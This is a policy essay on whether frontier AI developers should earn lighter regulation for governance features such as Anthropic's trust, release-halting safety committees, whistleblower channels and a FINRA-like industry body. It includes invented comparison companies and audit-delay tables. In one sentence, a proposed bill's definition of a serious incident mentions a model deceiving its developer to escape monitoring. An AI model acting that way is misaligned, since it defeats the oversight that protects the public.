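The power to elect directors is harder to remove, because it can belong to a separate class of shares. Variant explains that under Delaware law, a company can't take away a share class's rights without that class's consent. A regulator should still ask for every agreement that limits how the holder of those shares can vote. In October 2026, loops noticed that Anthropic's charter referred to an unpublished voting agreement, apparently with the trust as a party, and pointed out that it might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

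It is easy to check whether the trust has used its power to appoint directors, because appointments are public. When Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined Anthropic's board, the company announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority. A regulator would want the dates of every appointment and vacancy, the names of the people the trustees considered, and who had suggested them. The source of the suggestions matters because if the trustees always accept the managers' candidates, the managers are in effect choosing the board.

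A company can also weaken a trust's power over the board through the committee that approves candidates. Nasdaq's rules would normally require an independent nominating committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over its board makes it a "controlled company". KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, which the rule would have prevented because she is a founder. The trust needs the committee's consent to fill one of its four seats.

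The effects of these structural features are much harder to establish. A regulator would need minutes showing that directors elected by the trust had voted differently from the others, or had persuaded them. Unanimous votes would prove little either way, since boards often settle their disagreements before voting.

Ben & Jerry's shows how a board can keep its formal powers even after its members are removed. Under Unilever, the company's independent board kept authority over its social mission. According to Variant, a new parent company, Magnum, decided in late 2025 that the independent directors no longer qualified and removed them. The dispute is still in court. A regulator assessing an AI developer should ask who decides whether an overseer qualifies, and treat that as part of the removal rules.

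A regulator could check whether overseers have a financial stake in the company's success by requiring them to declare every year, under penalty for lying, their shares, consulting fees and job offers, and any donations from the company to organisations they run. It should also check whether the body they serve profits from the business, as OpenAI's nonprofit does. At the clothing company Patagonia, by contrast, a purpose trust holds all the voting shares but only 2 percent of the equity, and a separate nonprofit holds the rest.

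An overseer with no financial stake in the company may still want to be reappointed, and one on a one-year term may avoid offending the people who make that decision. This is a reason to ask about overseers' terms of office as well as their shares.

### A committee that can stop a release

A safety committee with the power to halt a release has the clearest connection to outcomes. A regulator should first confirm that the committee can forbid a release and not merely advise against it. Variant stresses this difference because a board can listen to advice and go ahead anyway. Companies don't always disclose who holds this power. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of executives. At OpenAI, managers can override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group, which is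 separate from the nonprofit's safety committee.

The best evidence of use would be a log covering every significant model, with four dates:

- when the developer finished its safety tests
- when the committee received the results
- when the committee decided
- when anyone outside the testing team began using the model

If the committee regularly receives results the day before a launch, its members can do little but approve it. The launch date should account for use inside the company, because a developer might otherwise use a model for months before calling anything a release. A committee may also lapse without anyone abolishing it. Variant reports that Google promised DeepMind's founders an independent ethics board, which met once before Google replaced it.

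Some good committees may never need to stop a release, so the regulator could test them with a drill. With the help of one or two people at the company, it would plant a fictional test result that indicates danger, then see whether the result reached the committee, how long that took, and what the members did next. Drills should be rare and varied because the company might learn to recognise them. A drill could also show whether the committee's power covers testing as well as releases, a question that mattered at OpenAI in July 2026.

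A regulator should check the committee's staff and budget separately, because part-time directors can't examine a frontier model by themselves. KSL reports that Anthropic's new board committee on safety and risk has two members, Narasimhan, who also runs a large drug company, and the former White House official Chris Liddell. Two people may be enough if a capable staff works for them, so a regulator would ask who prepares the directors' papers and who pays those staff.

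*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes OpenAI's arrangements at the time. The chief executive appointed the Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board. The group's members rotated every year and had no protection from dismissal. The board relied on this group to learn about dangerous capabilities, so it depended on people chosen by the executive it was supposed to oversee.

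Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, recommends borrowing from independent government agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the Fed pays its costs from interest on securities rather than annual funding from Congress. A developer could likewise require board approval for appointments to its safety team, protect the team's members from dismissal, and set aside funds that don't depend on the company's growth. Caputo accepts that this would slow decisions and take resources from products, and still expects outside regulation to be necessary.

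A regulator could verify most details of a safety team's staffing, pay and funding from the company's payroll, employment contracts and budget. It should also check how much computing power the team controls. A team with ten analysts and no computing budget can read the company's test results but can't repeat the tests. The company could also weaken the team by leaving posts vacant or borrowing its staff for product launches. Paying the staff mainly in company shares would give them a financial stake in the launches they review.

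### Reporting channels and executive pay

Employees may notice a danger before any committee does. According to the Future of Life Institute, California's and Illinois's AI safety laws require frontier developers to have an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks and violations, and to give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern. A company can't get much credit for having a channel that the law requires.

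The institute also scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. Anthropic got full marks on the criteria specific to AI safety, such as protecting people who report violations of the company's safety framework. But every company scored zero on measuring how well its whistleblowing system works, having an outsider certify it, and watching for retaliation after an investigation ends.

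Those zeros mean the institute found no evidence, so a company might be doing some of these things privately. But they give a regulator little information about how reporting channels are used, so the regulator should ask how many reports the company received, how long it took to respond, and which problems it fixed as a result. A low number of reports could mean that employees have nothing to report or that they are afraid to report it. The institute recommends an anonymous survey, with a target of at least 70 percent of staff agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The regulator should run the survey itself, because employees who are afraid of their managers may not trust one run by the company.

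The institute judged Meta's written reporting policy reasonable but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company. A regulator would therefore need to see a company's severance and confidentiality agreements as well as its reporting rules.

Executive pay is a weaker feature, partly because safety bonuses are usually small compared with executives' shareholdings. Suppose an executive owns $200 million in company shares and can earn a $1 million bonus for meeting safety targets. If releasing a model early raises the share price by 5 percent, the executive gains $10 million and loses at most the $1 million bonus.

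The company also has to choose which safety measure to tie bonuses to. If executives lose money whenever staff report an incident, they have a reason to discourage reports. If the target is to complete safety training, they can meet it without making any model safer. A regulator would ask for the bonus formula, the executives' total holdings and the history of payouts. If executives had received the full bonus every year, including years with serious incidents, the bonus would be ordinary pay in practice.

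### A government observer and advance notice

McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that a regulator could require a board observer, who attends meetings and reads the papers but has no vote. The observer can tell the regulator whether the board discusses safety, so the regulator needn't rely on the company's account. The right to an observer should be in an agreement that the company can't end alone, and it should cover committees as well as the full board.

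Directors can weaken a board observer's oversight by settling difficult questions over dinner and using the meeting to approve the result. They might also ask the observer to leave whenever lawyers give confidential advice. The regulator could compare the observer's notes with what it learns elsewhere about important decisions. If the board never discussed a release that worried the safety staff, either managers kept the issue from the directors or the directors dealt with it outside the meeting.

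Even a diligent board observer sees only what reaches the board. There is no public sign that OpenAI's directors were involved when staff restarted the tests that preceded the Hugging Face attack. An observer is therefore more useful for judging whether directors do their job than for finding dangerous models.

Advance notice of amendments is simpler to check. A regulator can compare the notices it receives with the company's public filings and the contracts it collects during inspections. But a company could send notice after everyone has agreed to the change, or bury an important amendment among dozens of trivial ones.

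The regulator should also read provisions that have not yet taken effect. KSL reports that Anthropic has planned for the possibility that someone not bound by its mission acquires the trust's special share, which is the strongest part of the structure. In that case, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, but the public would be relying on the purpose clause, which is the weakest part.

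### What outsiders measure now

The best-known outside rating of AI developers, from the Future of Life Institute, covers nine companies and has an indicator for legal structure, ownership and directors' duties. The indicator concentrates on binding mechanisms such as public benefit corporation status, limits on investors' returns and governing bodies with real powers. It covers the question about documents well and the question about removal in part.

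The institute's July 2026 entries have very little on how these structures are used or what outcomes they produce. For six of the nine companies, they state only that the company is for-profit, apart from a note that Google DeepMind is part of Google. The Anthropic entry repeats a summer 2025 description that treats the trust's right to choose a board majority as still in the future, although the trust gained that right in February 2026, well before the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The OpenAI entry describes the safety committee's role but not the delays its chair had testified about in May.

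The company-structure indicator also has no separate published score. Seven experts reviewed the evidence for the whole index, and those who graded governance gave each company a single grade for company structure and whistleblowing together. Each grader decided how to weight the two.

| Company | Governance and accountability grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B |
| OpenAI | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− |
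| Meta | D+ |
| xAI | F |

Google DeepMind has an ordinary corporate form, and the reviewers graded it just below OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls. The grades don't show whether the reviewers had a low opinion of OpenAI's structure or preferred Google's reporting policy.

The index does examine use in its indicator on reporting culture, which looks for documented cases of retaliation, restrictive agreements and staff departures linked to safety. The institute acknowledges that it relies mostly on public information and a voluntary survey, cannot verify companies' claims independently, and has to assume that their official reports are true. A regulator with the power to demand minutes and interview staff could do much better, but it couldn't use the institute's grades to decide which companies qualify for lighter regulation.

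### Two invented companies

Suppose a developer called Harrow released six frontier models in a year. Harrow is a public benefit corporation with a trust that elects most of its directors and a committee that can halt any release. Nobody can change either arrangement without the trustees' consent. But the committee has no staff, received the test results for four of the six models only after launch, and has never delayed or altered a release.

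Pell is an ordinary company whose chief executive created a safety office by memo and could close it at any time. The office has 40 staff and tested all six models before launch. It delayed two of them and altered a third. Government inspectors visited twice, repeated some of the tests and got similar results.

A regulator might give each company up to two points per question.

| Question | Harrow | Pell |
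|---|---|---|
| Is it in a binding document? | 2 | 0 |
| Is it safe from the people it restrains? | 2 | 0 |
| Has anyone used it, or could they? | 0 | 2 |
| Does it change outcomes? | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 4 |

The two companies have equal totals but are not equally safe. Suppose one of the six models at each company has a serious flaw. Pell's office catches such a flaw 80 percent of the time, and Harrow's engineers, without help from the committee, catch it 10 percent of the time. Harrow then releases an average of 0.9 flawed models a year, and Pell 0.2. Even if there were a 50 percent chance that Pell would close its office at the start of the year and catch only 10 percent of flaws, as Harrow does, its average would be 0.55.

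The figures are invented, but a working office that might close is safer than a permanent committee that does nothing, unless the office is certain to close. A perfect charter can't make up for a committee that sees the results too late, so a regulator shouldn't add up the points.

Neither company should get relief for its structure yet. Harrow could fix its problem fairly cheaply by hiring staff and sending its results to the committee on time. Pell would have to give someone else a say over the safety office, which its chief executive may resist. In the meantime, Pell could earn a modest benefit for its conduct, such as shorter reports. The regulator would still have to inspect Pell as often as before, because it relies on inspections to know the office works.

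### How much each feature should count

Regulators should give no weight to a public benefit corporation's purpose clause when deciding whether to grant relief. They should also disregard a safety bonus unless executives stand to lose about as much as they would gain from a rushed release. They should ignore policies that managers can rewrite by themselves, too. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous limits.

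The power to elect directors and the presence of disinterested overseers could support a case for relief but not justify it. They make it harder for investors or managers to abolish a safety committee, but they aren't evidence that the committee works. Reporting channels could also support the case if the regulator has evidence that employees use them and managers respond. A government observer could likewise support the case but not justify relief, since the observer mainly provides information. Regulators should require advance notice as a condition of any relief and give no credit for it.

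Only a safety committee that can halt releases, has its own staff and budget, and can't be removed by the people it restrains could justify lighter regulation. Inspectors should first confirm that the committee receives results in time and that the company follows its decisions, using real cases or drills. Regulators should then relax only paperwork requirements and continue inspections as before.

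## Reward the structure, require it, or disregard it

An effective safety committee doesn't by itself justify lighter rules for a company. A legislature could instead require such a committee at every frontier developer, reward only verified conduct, favour well-governed companies when awarding public contracts, or write rules that ignore structure.

Regulatory relief makes the most sense when a legislature can't pass a mandate or doesn't yet know what to require. Companies can try different designs at their own expense, and a company that would lose money by abolishing its safety committee has another reason to keep it. The EPA's experience with self-policing suggests that companies take a commitment more seriously if they made it without being threatened.

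But a regulator can't safely inspect a company less for having a committee without good evidence that the committee prevents accidents. Evidence that good would also be enough to justify a law requiring a committee at every developer, including careless ones that would never set one up voluntarily.

The exception is a feature that works but is far harder for some companies to adopt than for others. Anthropic created its trust when it was young, whereas Google would have to take votes away from existing shareholders to create one. A staffed safety committee best justifies relief, but it is also the easiest feature to require because any frontier developer can afford one.

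### Requiring it of everyone

The federal charter that McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe is the most far-reaching mandate. A federal regulator would charter every AI developer, set its governance requirements, monitor it, and revoke its charter if the developer behaved dangerously enough. Chartered companies would still have to follow other AI rules. A cautious company would no longer compete with American rivals whose structures favour profit, though McDonnell and Rozenshtein accept that developers could move abroad.

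The main objection is that Congress would impose an unproven design on the whole industry, so every developer would share any flaw in it. Revoking a charter is also the kind of drastic penalty that regulators seldom dare to use, so a workable charter would need milder penalties too.

Fan and Nguyen propose a narrower mandate. They would amend state corporate law to require AI startups to have a board committee on AI safety, similar to the audit committees of listed companies, with three independent directors who have expertise in AI safety. They admit that this would cost startups money they need for building models, but think the danger is serious enough to justify it. The committee would recommend a compliance framework to the board and require audits, but would not have the power to halt releases. A rule for startups would also not cover Google and Meta, and a company could avoid one state's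 law by incorporating in another.

Congress could also require Caputo's protections for internal safety teams. For example, a developer might need a good reason and its independent directors' approval to dismiss its senior safety officer. Caputo notes that American law has been moving away from such protections for the heads of government agencies. That trend concerns the president's control of the executive branch, so it shouldn't prevent Congress from protecting private employees.

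The practical objection is more serious. A chief executive who can't dismiss a safety officer can still appoint a timid one, or stop inviting a brave one to meetings. The protection would also make an incompetent officer harder to remove.

Some proposed mandates are much lighter. Anthropic has suggested that every covered company name an officer responsible for its safety framework and describe how it protects whistleblowers. Representative Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would make large developers explain which internal governance practices ensure that they follow their frameworks. These rules would cost little and help an investigator find the right person to question, but they wouldn't give that person any power.

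### A FINRA for AI

Another kind of mandate would have the industry help regulate itself. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that every American brokerage firm must join. It writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 firms, funds itself through industry fees, and answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a similar body to vet AI models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Google has also proposed a similar body.

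The best argument for such a body is expertise. Kevin Frazier, in a paper featured in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), writes that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging developers' safeguards. An industry-funded body could pay engineers market wages and update its rules without waiting for Congress. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, adds that compulsory membership would stop careful developers from losing out to careless ones, because all would follow the same rules.

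*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives a more detailed design. Any American company that has a model trained with at least 10^26 operations would have to join the body. Its examiners would check each company's models, including those that only employees use, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Safety officers who sign off on evaluations might need a licence from the body, and would be able to report directly to its board. A licence could make officers more willing to object, because they could take it to another employer if they resigned in protest.

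The body would treat Google and Anthropic alike, whatever their corporate form. Its own structure would matter instead, especially who sits on its board. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Thomas would likewise give independent governors a majority of two or three seats, with terms longer than four years, and let only the board remove them.

Industry funding is an obvious weakness. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares it to companies paying the agencies that rated their debt, a practice that damaged public trust in ratings in the 2008 financial crisis. The AI body might also have only a dozen members. Thomas replies that a dozen companies are easier to watch than 3,000, which is true, but a dozen can also agree more easily on what they want their regulator to overlook.

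The Cato Institute argues that the Constitution lets private bodies use coercive power only under government control, and that tighter control brings back the delays self-regulation was meant to avoid. This has already happened in finance, where Congress greatly expanded the SEC's power over self-regulatory bodies in 1975. More recently, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through an expedited process before the SEC had reviewed the case.

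Cato would instead have separate private bodies for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, each overseen by an agency that knows the field. The government would still decide whether to block a model or punish a company. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, also accepts self-regulatory bodies only as one part of AI regulation. Such a body could be a reasonable way to run a mandate if its examiners are independent, but it gives no reason to examine well-governed members less.

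### Conduct, contracts and size

Lighter regulation for verified good conduct, which the EU already offers in a mild form, is open to every developer. However, the Council on Foreign Relations warns that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a certificate can go out of date when a developer changes its system. Good conduct also doesn't bind a company's future managers, whereas a well-designed corporate structure might.

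*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes requiring developers to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. The government would check whether those regulators achieved set results, such as a low rate of fraudulent transactions. Thomas objects to a similar proposal because the government's experts would have to run their own tests to know whether the private auditors' results were valid. The approach suits fraud better than catastrophes, because the government can't wait for enough catastrophes to calculate a rate.

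A preference in public contracts would not change safety rules. If the government chose the wrong company, it would pay too much or get a worse product, but inspectors would still check the company. Thomas suggests making compliance with approved safety standards a condition of federal purchases, which the president could do before Congress acts.

Governments buy AI for their own purposes, and a government in an arms race could waive the procurement preference for whichever model its military wanted most. The preference would also give little incentive to a developer that sells mainly to consumers.

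Finally, a legislature could ignore structure and set duties by size, as the FRONTIER Act would (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published safety framework and an annual compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

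In September, senators were negotiating a draft bill that also regulated conduct, combining a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A company can't easily evade such rules by amending its charter, and they apply to Meta as much as to OpenAI.

The objection is that audits are occasional, and between them the public depends on people inside the company whom managers may be able to dismiss. A regulator that ignored governance might not learn that a safety team had been removed until the next bad test result. But a regulator can investigate governance without rewarding it. Under the FRONTIER Act, outside verifiers would assess a very large developer's governance policies, and a good assessment would not excuse the developer from anything.

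### Who would gain from relief

OpenAI and Anthropic would be the first candidates for lighter regulation, so their rivals would reasonably ask who had written the criteria. Both companies, along with Google, have published blueprints for federal legislation, according to ARI (2026), an AI policy group. If Congress listed preferred structures by name, each company would have a reason to lobby for its own. The regulator should instead define what a safety committee must be able to do, without copying an existing company's charter. The Council on Foreign Relations also suggests that no industry money should influence safety standards.

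Whether relief entrenches these companies depends on its size. Thomas argues that compliance costs do little to keep out newcomers when a frontier model already costs billions of dollars. If so, skipping a few audits would save too little to matter either. An exemption from pre-release review would matter much more. Under Google's proposal, developers would submit models for review up to thirty days before release, so an exempt company could launch a month ahead of an equally careful rival.

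A conglomerate can't easily adopt Anthropic's structure. Google DeepMind has no shareholders of its own who could hand control of its board to a trust, and Google's investors also own a search engine and an advertising business. This would be a weak objection to rewarding the structure if a trust were the only way to make developers safer, because regulation exists to protect the public, not to give companies equal chances. But Google could give a staffed committee a binding right to halt DeepMind's releases without changing the rest of the company, and regulatory relief should be open to any company that does this. SpaceX could also qualify, but only if Elon Musk accepted a committee he couldn't replace.

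Government-appointed directors would bring a different risk. McDonnell and Rozenshtein propose only a few such seats, which they compare to a "golden share", a special stake that would give banking regulators a say in important banks. But at Anthropic, where neither the trust nor the founders can install a majority alone, even one government appointee, in the seventh seat, could decide any dispute between them.

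The appointee would probably follow the president's wishes, since, as Thomas points out, the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. Thomas also describes how the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable a newly released model, before informal negotiations ended the restrictions. A director inside the company could apply similar pressure with much less publicity. A non-voting observer would be safer, but should still have a fixed term and a written duty not to pass on commercial secrets.

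### A version with limits

If a legislature still wants to reward structure, it should limit the damage done when it rewards a company by mistake. It could do this largely through the following rules.

1. Every developer keeps the same core duties, including safety tests before release, incident reports, access for outside assessors and compliance with emergency orders.
2. Relief changes only the amount of routine paperwork or the time between scheduled audits.
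3. Inspectors still make unannounced checks, as often as at any other developer.
4. The status ends automatically after a serious incident or an unannounced change of control.
5. The status expires unless the company proves again that it qualifies.

Several of these rules have precedents. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that every covered developer's safety framework should have to meet minimum federal standards because the leading developers have retreated from their own safety commitments. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if only the developer's own staff were using it. The earlier Great American AI Act draft would have let a federal official order audits outside the regular schedule, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

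Regulators could also use the FRONTIER Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers the theft of a model, loss of control over it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows greater danger. Losing the status automatically after such an incident could tempt a company to hide it, so the penalty for hiding one should be much worse. A company that reports promptly might regain its status after an investigation, while one that conceals an incident should lose it for years. Some companies would lose the status through no fault of their own, for example after a foreign government stole a model, but the only consequence would be an earlier audit.

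Regulatory relief should expire, and normal scrutiny resume, unless the developer shows that its structure still works. That puts the burden of proof on the company, where it should have been at Silicon Valley Bank. By contrast, a final emergency order against a developer under the FRONTIER Act would lapse after 90 days unless the government made a fresh finding of danger.

### Twelve months or eighteen

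The FRONTIER Act would require an independent audit of every large developer every 12 months. Suppose lawmakers added an exception that extended this to 18 months for any developer whose safety committee passes the four-question test. If an audit costs $3 million, a qualifying company would save an average of $1 million a year.

A hypothetical developer, Tarn, qualifies in January 2028, just after an audit. In March its managers begin sending test results to the committee only after each launch. Auditors on the ordinary schedule would find out in January 2029. With the relief, they find out in July 2029, six months later. If Tarn releases a model every two months, three more models reach the public in that time without a real committee review. One of them might be dangerous, and a later audit can't undo the harm.

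The average harm from such a mistake depends on how good the audits are and whether anyone checks between them. The table is based on three assumptions: a lapse is equally likely to begin at any time, unannounced checks happen at random once a year on average, and these checks always find a lapse that is under way.

| Checks in place | Average delay, 12-month audits | Average delay, 18-month audits | Cost of the relief |
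|---|---|---|---|
| Audits that always find the lapse | 6 months | 9 months | 3 months |
| Audits that find it 70% of the time | 11.1 months | 16.7 months | 5.6 months |
| Audits that always find it, plus unannounced checks | 4.4 months | 5.8 months | 1.4 months |

Unannounced checks cut the harm from a mistaken award by more than half, but about one lapse in eight would still go undetected for more than a year on the longer schedule, compared with none on the ordinary one. The FRONTIER Act would add a further safeguard for very large developers by requiring them to use a licensed verifier at least every six months, according to PolicyRisk. That duty belongs in the floor, and the relief should never waive or weaken it.

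These limits make the relief fairly safe but leave companies little reason to change. Under the compliance inequality, the threat of losing $1 million adds only $200,000 to the expected cost of a violation if inspectors have a one-in-five chance of catching it. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act's fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation. Saving $1 million a year won't persuade Google to give a committee power over its most valuable product. A large public contract might, and a mandate would not need Google's agreement.
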